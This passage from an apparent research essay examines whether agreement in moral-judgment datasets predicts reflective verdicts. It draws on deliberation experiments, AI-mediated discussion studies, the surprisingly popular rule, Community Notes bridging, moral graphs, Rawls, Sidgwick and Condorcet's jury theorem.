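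Members' first opinions predicted their group's verdict. In the first experiment, if a group's members had mostly leaned towards accepting a choice, the odds of a higher group rating were about five times as great. But in that experiment, the group's verdict didn't carry over into what its members thought afterwards.

A similar reversal occurred with real money in *Deliberation and Polarization*, where 216 people divided sums between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion moved their decisions towards fair shares in both like-minded and mixed groups, but the effect disappeared when participants went back to deciding alone. This may be partly because keeping money is tempting in a way that blaming a stranger is not.

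Keshmirian reviews two conformity experiments with conflicting results. In one, people's private attitudes changed to match the majority opinion, but in the other, people changed only the judgments they gave in public. Anyone collecting reflected judgments should therefore ask people privately after a discussion, because it's possible that no member privately agrees with the group's verdict.

### Time, reasons and the order of cases

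Other researchers have manipulated how much people think, mostly using dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. According to Keshmirian's review, encouraging people to reflect or giving them mathematical puzzles beforehand made them more willing to accept the harm. Giving them a second mental task made them less willing, as did limiting their time in some studies.

If those effects are reliable, thinking moves people towards the better outcome when it conflicts with a rule, so the content of a case helps to predict which way they will move. The vote split alone can't show this, because a case with a 60-to-40 vote may or may not involve such a conflict. But the studies compare averages under different conditions, and an average can shift because a few people changed a lot or because many changed a little. They also measure the effect of a brief manipulation, not what someone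 would conclude after a week of argument.

Professional philosophers should be a good test of longer reflection, since many of them have spent years on these dilemmas. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested them for order effects, in which the verdict on one case depends on which cases came before it. Philosophers' judgments shifted with the order about as much as those of two comparison groups. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is more worrying than the shift in verdicts, because a reflective person would use principles to correct a first reaction.

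In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) asked participants to pause and reflect on two moral puzzles. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. The other puzzle describes the same outcomes of a disease programme either as lives saved or as lives lost. During the pause, participants were to consider "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case". This did not reduce the effects of order or wording on their judgments. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they had held a stable opinion before the study, or who claimed expertise on the issues in question.

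An order effect is a difference between group averages, so the order may not have affected many individual philosophers, and a pause in a questionnaire is short. Still, the results are evidence against identifying reflected judgments by making people wait or by asking them whether they have already made up their minds. They also suggest that the order in which a person sees the cases could change her considered verdicts, so researchers who collect such verdicts need to vary the order.

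### Deliberation with an AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used their AI system, the Habermas Machine, to automate part of running a discussion. Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom discussed political and social questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to one another directly.

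In the system that Tessler and colleagues tested, each participant first writes a short opinion in private. A language model turns the opinions into several draft group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses those predictions to simulate an election. The participants rank the best drafts and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for another vote. When the researchers compared the first-round statements with ones by human mediators, participants preferred the system's 56% of the time.

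Participants also rated their positions before and after the session. The team measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their groups did not come closer together. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants reacted to percentages alone. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a group's agreement can stay the same while its members move in opposite directions, and people probably feel less pressure from a few strangers' paragraphs than from a large vote.

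Writing down one's reasons and criticising a statement that includes other people's reasons is closer to reflection than looking at a vote. But the system is designed to produce a statement that people will endorse, and they might endorse it because it is fair to everyone rather than because it changed their minds. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. In a public discussion of the system, described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, Jose L. Marti asked whether it helps people reach agreement by reasoning or merely refines what they already shared.

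Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine was simply pushing people towards the majority view. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards that view did not move further towards it. This makes crude steering a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that good arguments caused the shift.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to discuss one of three policies by text in groups of three: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance), or letting police use live facial recognition. Before the discussion, each participant spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to stay neutral and asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered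 similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

| Activity before the discussion | Changed their rating during the activity | Average change by the end (points on a 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.73 |
| Written questions | 23.0% | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.79 |

The video group shows how many people change an answer within minutes without any help to reflect. If the same share of the chatbot group would have changed their answers anyway, that accounts for more than half of the changes in that group. Without the video group, a researcher would have attributed all of the chatbot group's changes to reflection.

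By the end, the groups no longer differed in how much their views had changed overall. People who had talked to the chatbot changed more before the discussion and less during it, so the chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that discussion would have produced anyway. Participants who thought through the written questions alone took slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video, perhaps because people left to themselves tend to rehearse the case for their own side.

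Like Tessler and colleagues, Li and colleagues took their last measurement straight after the discussion. Both experiments can therefore show that people changed their positions, but not that they still held the new ones the next day.

### Did the first split predict the movement?

Tessler and colleagues provide some direct evidence on whether initial votes predict change. In most discussions, the group disagreed at the start. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of those discussions, depending on the set of groups, and the smaller side grew in 20% to 26%. The majority was more likely to grow than the minority, but predicting that it would grow would often have been wrong.

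The team also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All of its groups discussed the same nine questions, so the movement on each question is visible across many groups. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them:

| Position | Support before | Support after | Odds of support multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | 2.0 |
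| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | 1.8 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | 1.6 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | 1.7 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | 1.3 |

Opinion moved furthest, in percentage points, on the three most divided questions. This is partly because a position that starts with 77% support can gain at most 23 points. Measured in odds, which account for this limit, opinion on the minimum wage moved about as much as opinion on asylum. Answers on Brexit did not change at all, even though the issue had divided British voters 52 to 48 in the 2016 referendum.

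The three policies that Li and colleagues used loosely fit the same pattern. Participants' views on public broadcasting were so one-sided that more than half of the groups discussing it had no opposing members, and the average position hardly moved. Opinion was less one-sided on Medicaid and facial recognition, and the average moved by about a third of a point. But with only three policies, the subject matter could easily explain the difference.

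Controversy may therefore weakly predict how far opinion will move, but it predicts the direction less well. The questions about prison, national pride and asylum each began with about 60% of participants on one side, either supporting the position or not supporting it, a split similar to the wedding vote. On prison, the larger group grew. On national pride and asylum, it shrank, and supporters went from a minority to a majority. The evidence was weaker for the shift on national pride than for the other two, and all of these analyses were exploratory.

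## Signals in disagreement beyond the share of votes

The vote share is a poor guide to which way opinion will move, so researchers need other information. They can get it by asking people to predict one another's answers, by tracking who usually disagrees with whom, or by asking which of the values behind the answers is wiser.

### Answers that beat their predicted share

Most people who are unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because they know it as a large and historic city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find the right answer in such cases. Each person gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people will say yes. The researcher averages the predictions and selects the "surprisingly popular" answer,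 the one that got more votes than people predicted.

Their model of the Philadelphia question has two possible worlds. If Philadelphia is the capital, 20/21 of people say yes. If it isn't, 2/3 still say yes, because few have heard of Harrisburg. Before consulting their own memory, people all give a probability of 7/12 to Philadelphia being the capital. Someone whose memory suggests yes then updates by Bayes' rule:

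$$P(\text{capital} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\cdot\frac{2}{3}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

This person predicts a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, which is 6/7. Someone whose memory suggests no gives Philadelphia only a 1/6 chance of being the capital and predicts a yes share of 5/7. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, 2/3 of people say yes, and the average predicted yes share is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or 81%. The correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular because it gets 33% of the votes when people predicted 19% on average.

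Votes and confidence can't replace the predictions. To prove this, Prelec and colleagues built a second model, for the question whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The votes and confidence are identical to those in the Philadelphia model:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
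| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The general argument is short. Let $a^*$ be the correct answer, $a$ the wrong one and $v^*$ a vote for the correct one. A person with private evidence $s$ predicts that the correct answer's share will be

$$p(v^* \mid s) = p(a^* \mid s)\,p(v^* \mid a^*) + p(a \mid s)\,p(v^* \mid a).$$

An answer gets more votes in the world where it is correct than in the world where it isn't, so $p(v^* \mid a^*)$ is the larger of the two shares. Each person's prediction is an average of the two, so unless people are certain of the correct answer, they underestimate its share of the vote.

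This proof assumes that one answer is correct. It also assumes that people share the same background knowledge, know how the votes would divide in each world, and differ only in their private evidence. The informed minority matters because "no" votes must be more common when Philadelphia isn't the capital than when it is. If nobody had heard of Harrisburg, the votes would carry no information about which world is real. Prelec and colleagues point out that the rule finds the best answer given the available evidence, and that this evidence can be misleading.

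They tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, the diagnosis of skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall and 48% fewer on the capitals. The improvement on general knowledge was only 14%, partly because those participants mostly predicted splits close to even, which gave the rule few chances to overturn a majority. All the items had checkable answers. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings, but also assumes that a true ranking exists. There appears to be no published test of the rule on moral verdicts.

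In the wedding story, suppose 60% of readers blame the man, but they had predicted, on average, that 75% would. The verdict that clears him is then surprisingly popular, with 40% of the votes against a predicted 25%. Perhaps the 40% noticed a detail late in the post, such as that the sister had invited every other relative's partner. That would be like knowing about Harrisburg, and the others might change their verdicts if someone pointed out the detail. The rule would then predict which way people change their verdicts on reflection, which is the best reason to try it on moral questions.

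But the same numbers could arise if the 40% put partners before siblings and the other readers didn't realise how common that priority is. Those readers would then have misjudged public opinion but could still be right about the wedding.

People who differ in values may also make biased predictions. Suppose 60% blame the man and 40% clear him, and each side overestimates its own support by 15 points. Those who blame him then predict 75% blame, and those who clear him predict 45%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 45 = 63%, which is more than the actual 60%, so the rule clears him. Whenever both sides overestimate their own support by the same amount, the rule overturns the majority on any question.

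People could also manipulate the result by predicting a low share for the verdict they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a payment scheme called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Such payments might make people more honest about their moral views but can't ensure that they have thought those views through.

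Existing moral datasets can't be used to test the surprisingly popular rule. Scruples has annotators' votes but not their predictions of how others would vote, and Social Chemistry 101 has workers' estimates of agreement but not their own verdicts. A new dataset could collect both votes and predictions by asking each annotator only one more question. Researchers would also have to collect the judgments people make after reflection, to see whether they move towards the surprisingly popular verdict more often than towards the majority one.

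### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A verdict that people with opposed outlooks share seems to deserve more weight than one that appeals to only one side. Bridging-based ranking methods favour such agreement. The largest system to use one is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write notes that correct posts or add context, other users rate the notes, and X publicly shows those that score high enough.

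Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm, using the feature's original name. Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). They don't state their politics. The algorithm infers their viewpoints from their past ratings, by fitting a model that predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

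Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint, and X uses it to decide which notes to show.

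The algorithm chooses all these numbers together to minimise

$$\sum_{u,n} (r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2),$$

where the sum covers every observed rating. The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints, so the model uses viewpoint to explain as much as it can. A note gets a high intercept only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. The original threshold for showing a note was 0.40, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses it, with the same penalties.

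Suppose the items being rated are two verdicts instead of notes, and the raters form two equally large camps with opposed viewpoints, at $f_u = 1$ and $f_u = -1$. Verdict A has 60% support in both camps, and verdict B has 100% in one and 20% in the other. Leaving out leniency and the penalties, $\mu + i_n$ is a verdict's average support across the two camps, and $f_n$ is half the difference in support between them.

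| | Verdict A | Verdict B |
|---|---|---|
| Support in camp 1 | 60% | 100% |
| Support in camp 2 | 60% | 20% |
| Vote share if the camps vote in equal numbers | 60% | 60% |
| Vote share if camp 1 casts 80% of the votes | 60% | 84% |
| Vote share if camp 2 casts 80% of the votes | 60% | 36% |
| $\mu + i_n$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $f_n$ | 0 | 0.4 |

Both verdicts have the same intercept, even though only A has majority support in both camps. When the camps cast equal numbers of votes, the intercept adds no information beyond the vote share. It helps when one camp casts most of the votes, because it stays the same while B's vote share varies between 36% and 84%. An earlier version of Birdwatch approved notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, so B could have passed just because more of its supporters voted.

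A researcher can only tell A from B by looking at $f_n$ or at support in the less favourable camp, which is 60% for A and 20% for B. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) define a score that doesn't require fixed camps. They divide people into those who approve of another comment and those who don't, measure whether a statement has approval from both groups, and average the result over all such divisions.

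A low intercept can also mean that a verdict has few votes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty now has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero. A verdict whose intercept would approach 0.6 with many votes gets only about 0.6 × 8/17 = 0.28 with eight votes, the median in Scruples. It would need 18 votes to reach 0.40.

Bridging has done well on factual disputes. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans in particular found the algorithm's notes more helpful, by about ten percentage points.

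Nobody appears to have fitted this model to moral verdicts, although enough data may exist. Wojcik and colleagues used 124,241 ratings from 3,261 people. Henderson and colleagues collected a larger set of verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole, but it has only about 16 per person, compared with 38 in the Wojcik data. Scruples wouldn't work because it doesn't record who cast each vote.

Some features of the system would need to change. Before the final fit, Birdwatch removed raters who matched fewer than 66% of the provisional labels. This rule and a filter on people who had written poor notes removed about half of all raters. With moral verdicts, the 66% rule would exclude sincere dissenters, much as the vetting of workers for Dilemmas may have done. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still places people on a single scale. The forum's members may divide differently over family loyalty than over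 money, and a single scale can't represent both divisions.

In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million links shared on Facebook and found that a simple version of bridging could lower the ranking of links about controversial topics. A researcher who kept only the moral items with high bridging scores might similarly lose the contested ones.

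A perfect bridging score would still measure only how broadly people accept a verdict, and both camps may have overlooked the same thing. Agreement across camps may help predict reflective stability if it makes a shared oversight less likely, but this hypothesis needs testing. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examines whether agreement on notes lasts. This kind of stability also differs from reflective stability, because a note can lose agreement when new raters arrive, even if no earlier rater changes their mind.

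### Judgments about which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject bridging as a way to combine people's values. They argue that people's values improve as people learn, so choosing the values that bridge a population means choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They instead propose a moral graph, a network of values in which each link records that people consider one value wiser than another in a particular context.

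They built one with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. The process took a median of 15 minutes:

1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what the answer should take into account. If a participant replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to.
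2. The chatbot summarised the answers on a "values card", a short list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, includes signs of genuine curiosity. The system merged cards that expressed the same value.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Participants read three stories each and judged whether the person had become wiser.
4. If a majority said yes, the graph gained a link from the first value to the second.
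5. The PageRank algorithm, which Google's founders devised for web pages, ranked the values. A value ranks higher if people judged it wiser than other values, especially values that had themselves come out ahead of others.

One value is "wiser" than another here if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what mattered about the other value or balances it with further concerns. Participants thought a parent who moved from discipline to curiosity became wiser, since both values aim at a sense of achievement. They did not think this about moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment, which serves a different good.

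In the wedding story, someone who clears the man may value standing by a partner whom the family excludes, and someone who blames him may value keeping a relationship open after being hurt. People on both sides might agree that it is wiser to tell the sister plainly how the exclusion hurt and then decide with the partner whether to go. Unlike the 60-to-40 vote, this agreement would suggest where reflection might lead. If they found no such shared value, the graph would have no link there.

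The final graph had 85 values, 100 links and only one small cycle, a loop of values each judged wiser than the next. The process represented participants well, according to 89.1% of them. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. The paper later describes this result as participants endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim, because people can accept that a vote was fair and still think the winner was wrong.

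There is some evidence that the graph can bring out a minority's knowledge. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, participants mentioned having had or considered one. They most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of these conversations. As judgments accumulated, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. These participants may resemble the minority who know about Harrisburg, but this is one value on one question, and there is no known correct answer to show whether it deserved to rank first.

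The links are also majority votes, probably with few voters. If all 500 participants judged three stories each, they gave 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per link on average. A link could therefore come from a split as close as the wedding's.

The stories are a bigger problem, because Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by showing other participants an equally convincing story for the opposite change. If those participants approved of that change too, the link would measure how persuasive the story was. Until someone runs this test, the near-absence of cycles means little.

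The interviews may also hide real disagreement. One participant began by calling abortion murder and ended with a card that tells the chatbot to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that it should do so only for Christians, since encouraging people in other faiths would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her values, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians". The published transcript ends there, without a revised card.

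For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues put the same abortion question to 300 other Americans on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's comments and which promotes comments with support across different groups. This nearly tests bridging on a moral question, but participants voted on how a chatbot should respond, not on whether an act was wrong. Participants in the moral graph study rated their process higher than Polis participants rated theirs, both for representing what they cared about and for trustworthiness. Those ratings measure satisfaction, so they don't show which method came closer to people's considered judgments.

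The moral graph comes closer to reflection than the other two methods, because participants examine their own reasons and then read a case for a different value. But it records broad approval of a change in a fictional person's values. Klingefjord and colleagues report no second round in which participants judged the same stories again, and they didn't ask for verdicts on conduct before and after. A participant who agrees that the parent in a story grew wiser by replacing discipline with curiosity might still take away their own child's computer.

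## When agreement is evidence for a considered moral judgment

Of 100 annotators, 97 blame the man who read his sister's diary aloud at a family dinner. It is natural to infer that they would still blame him after a week of thought and argument. Written out in full, the inference is:

1. Most annotators sincerely gave the same verdict on the same question.
2. They knew the relevant facts and had nothing to gain from their answer.
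3. They did not copy one another, and no shared mistake pushed them all in the same direction.
4. The best explanation of their agreement is therefore that there are strong reasons for the verdict, which most people can recognise.
5. Most of them would therefore give the same verdict after reflection.

A vote count shows that people gave the same verdict, but not whether they were sincere, knew the facts or made up their own minds, so those premises need separate evidence. Even 97 sincere, well-informed and independent people might all recognise the reasons on one side without having heard those on the other. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of what they would think after hearing them.

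### Considered judgments

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, looked for principles that could settle conflicts between people's interests. He proposed to find them by studying moral judgments people already make, much as a logician might work out the rules for weighing evidence by studying cases where people find evidence convincing. But he would use only the considered judgments of competent judges.

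Rawls's competent judge needs no more than normal intelligence. He knows ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, and is willing to reconsider in light of new ones. He knows his biases and tries to allow for them, and he can imagine each person's interest as if it were his own. Rawls deliberately left a judge's verdicts and principles out of this definition. He wanted to use the fact that competent judges seem to follow a principle as evidence for it, which would be circular if they had to follow the principle to count as competent.

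A considered judgment must then meet seven conditions. Votes on r/AmItheAsshole, the forum behind Scruples, meet some of them:

| Condition in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* | Votes on the forum |
|---|---|
| The judge is safe from the consequences of the verdict | Mostly met, since commenters are strangers to the people involved |
| The judge does not stand to gain from it | Mostly met |
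| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | Met by most stories, if they are true |
| Careful inquiry into the facts came first, and everyone concerned could state their side | Not met, because readers have only the author's account |
| The judge feels certain | Unknown, because the dataset keeps only the verdicts |
| Competent judges at other times and places give the same verdict on similar cases | Unknown, because the votes come from one forum and nobody checked the voters' competence |
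| The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles | Unknown |

The forum meets one of Rawls's conditions better than much of experimental moral psychology does. He excluded hypothetical cases, which rules out runaway trolleys and invented kidney patients, because he wanted problems that people had met and had a chance to think about. The forum's worst failure is that readers never hear from the other party. In the wedding story, they know the sister's reasons only from the man's account.

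Rawls calls the requirement that competent judges agree "stability". If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and a third can't decide, none of their verdicts is stable, so none is a considered judgment. Rawls requires stability because it "seems unreasonable to have any confidence" in a judgment that competent people dispute. Agreement among competent judges is therefore part of what makes a judgment considered, so it can't also be independent evidence that the judgment is considered.

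If competent readers split 60 to 40 on the wedding, neither verdict can be a considered judgment in this sense, however long the readers think. Discarding such cases made sense for Rawls, who wanted secure data for finding principles. It would be a mistake for a researcher who wants to know whether each person's verdict survives reflection, because it would answer that question in advance for every contested case. A person can hold a reflected judgment even if everyone else who reflected disagrees.

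Judgments that meet all seven conditions can still change. Rawls gives the example of competent people who blame someone for a trait he would have had whatever he chose. When they are shown that this conflicts with the rule against blaming people for such traits, they often keep the rule and withdraw the blame. The judgments are the best starting point available, but a principle that fits other judgments well can overturn them.

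He later developed this back-and-forth into the method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts judgments and principles until they fit together. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) recommends the wide form of this method for training language models. In the wide form, the person also considers relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. For instance, a finding that people's answers depend on how a question is worded might lower the person's confidence in a particular answer. Critics object that two people could complete the process with different but equally coherent sets of beliefs. Brophy replies that one can still compare these sets by how much they explain and how well they fit the facts. If that comparison ends in a tie, the two people will still disagree after careful reflection.

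### Consensus as a necessary condition

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave agreement a more limited role. In *Methods of Ethics*, he set four conditions for having the greatest possible confidence in a principle that seems self-evident. Its terms must be clear and precise, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, and it must not conflict with other principles accepted on the same basis. Other people must also not deny it, unless we have more reason to suspect them of error than ourselves.

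In this scheme, when two people disagree and neither has more reason to suspect an error in the other's view than in his own, comparing their views should leave both temporarily neutral. Agreement only removes that obstacle. Sidgwick calls the absence of disagreement an "indispensable negative condition" of certainty. He concedes that general consent is practically the only evidence most people have for their most important beliefs. But his example is science, where people trust a consensus because they believe the experts have each seen the evidence. On a forum, nobody knows how many of the 97 examined the case rather than simply reacting to it.

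People can also agree because they have learned the same custom. Sidgwick observes that people often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as what is right, and only discover on reflection that custom alone decides what is polite. If nearly all readers of a wedding story condemn a guest for wearing white, their agreement may show only that they know the custom. Whether they would keep that verdict after reflection depends on whether they think breaking the custom wrongs anybody.

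His requirement of precision raises a further problem. He examined the moral maxims of common sense and found that nearly everyone accepts them while they are vague, but that the agreement disappears once someone states them exactly. Almost everybody would accept that brothers and sisters should support each other, but people divide over a more exact version, such as "A brother must attend his sister's wedding even if she excludes his partner of three years." The amount of agreement in a dataset therefore depends partly on how general its items are. A rule of thumb may have 95% support because it is vague enough for each reader to fill in the exceptions they prefer.

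### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 that makes the value of agreement exact. It concerns a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If each member is right with the same probability $p$, and their chances are independent, the majority of an odd number $n$ of people is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

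Eleven people who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority 75% of the time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, their votes are like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, so more tosses make a correct majority more likely. With 101 people, the majority is correct 98% of the time. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is correct 25% of the time, and adding people makes a correct majority less likely.

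Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, even when voters don't communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, point out that anything that influences several voters at once, such as a misleading witness or an overheated courtroom, makes their errors coincide. The table shows how much this matters when each voter is right 60% of the time overall. In the third row, everyone else copies one member's vote half of the time. In the fourth, each voter is right 70% of the time in the three-quarters of cases where the evidence is helpful, and 30% of the time in the rest, where it is misleading.

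| Voters | One voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of a huge group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 60% | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Independent, right 40% of the time | 40% | 25% | Nearly 0% |
| Half of the time, copy a leader who is right 60% of the time | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| Share evidence that misleads in a quarter of cases | 60% | 71% | 75% |

Copying removes nearly all of the group's advantage. If the leader is wrong, another member votes correctly only by not copying and then getting the answer right, which has probability $(1-c)p$, where $c$ is the chance of copying. A large group can outvote a mistaken leader only if this probability exceeds one half, so $c$ must be below $1 - 1/(2p)$. For voters who are right 60% of the time, that limit is one in six. On a forum, the first or most popular comment could easily have this much influence.

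When voters share misleading evidence, adding more voters doesn't correct the error. In the table's last row, a million voters are about as reliable as eleven independent ones. When the shared evidence is helpful, 70% of them vote for the correct answer, and when it is misleading, 70% vote for the wrong one. Someone who sees only the 70-to-30 split can't tell whether the evidence was helpful or misleading. More votes would measure the split more precisely, but the chance that the majority is right would stay at three in four. Readers of a forum anecdote all rely on the same narrator, so their votes may all depend on what the narrator left out.

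A shared upbringing can make people's judgments less independent, just as shared evidence can. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamous lives, rather than the other way round. If he was right, ten thousand votes for monogamy from one society are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten thousand. Even scores that reward agreement between opposed camps can't detect a bias that both camps share.

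Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion need not be harmful, even though it makes votes more alike. The evidence people exchange becomes part of the evidence they all share, and their votes can still be independent given that shared evidence. Ideally, the exchange also makes each person a better judge. The same may hold for moral cases when people exchange reasons, though not when they exchange only verdicts.

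### What it would mean for a moral verdict to be right

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and some critics deny that political or moral questions do. Moral realists, who think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, can apply it directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, others can apply it too, because even moral facts that a society constructs can serve as the correct answer, provided that they exist before the group votes and don't depend on how it votes.

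A natural proposal for vote data is to count a person's first verdict as right if it matches the verdict they would reach on reflection. Each voter then has a separate correct answer, and the proposal requires no moral truth beyond people's own judgments. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a similar idea for preferences, in which a voter can be mistaken about what he really prefers, but large groups will still, under plausible conditions, identify what most people really prefer.

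Suppose 70 of 100 readers would clear the man in the wedding story on reflection, and 30 would blame him. If each reader's first verdict has a 60% chance of matching their reflected one, about 54 readers will clear him at first (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30). A majority clears him both times, but the first vote is much closer than the reflected one.

That result depends on errors being equally common in both directions. Perhaps staying away from a wedding sounds bad, so that readers who would clear the man after reflection do so at first only half of the time, while those who would blame him after reflection do so at first 90% of the time. If 70 of 100 readers would clear him after reflection, then 38 clear him at first and 62 blame him. This is close to the story's actual vote of 60 to 40, even though most readers would clear him after reflection. A researcher would need both the first and the reflected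 verdicts from at least some of the readers to tell these situations apart.

### Four combinations of agreement and reflective stability

Agreement and reflective stability can vary separately, so there are four combinations:

| | Verdicts would mostly survive reflection | Verdicts would often change |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | Parents have a responsibility to take care of their children | The authorities should punish heretics, as many medieval Europeans believed |
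| **People are divided** | Whether an insult justifies violence, if the culture of honour is a deep difference in values | Whether slavery is acceptable, while this was still a matter of debate |

The belief in parental responsibility belongs in the first cell because it has survived scrutiny from people who look for objections to moral claims. Folke Tersman's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists it with the belief that pain is bad among those that almost all ethicists accept. The main exceptions are error theorists, who reject it only because they hold that all positive moral claims are false. That the belief is still accepted after determined criticism is better evidence of reflective stability than the number of people who hold it.

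For centuries, most people in Catholic Europe seem to have accepted that the authorities should punish heretics. But anyone who disagreed had good reason to keep quiet, so this apparent agreement fails the condition that judges be safe from the consequences of their verdicts. Rawls uses the Inquisition to illustrate a different failure. Its defenders argued that heretics led other people to damnation, a belief that no ordinary evidence supports. People whose verdict depends on an unsupported factual belief may abandon the verdict if they lose the belief.

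A medieval villager might not have changed his mind after a week of reflection, because he would still have had the same beliefs about damnation and would have discussed them with neighbours who shared them. Reflective stability therefore depends on which information and arguments the reflection includes. People can hold a verdict through a week of sincere thought and then abandon it when they learn something new. The change over centuries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who now condemn the practice are not the ones who approved of it. Later generations may have grown up with a different consensus without reflecting any more than their ancestors did.

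People disagreed about slavery for much of its history, though it is a familiar example of a practice that was once approved of and later condemned. Tersman notes that some realists cite it as an issue that people once debated intensely and that is now much less controversial. Many of slavery's defenders profited from it, and enslaved people seldom had a chance to put their case to those who decided. If people had corrected for self-interest and heard everyone concerned, slavery would have lost much of its support, so careful thought could be expected to resolve the disagreement.

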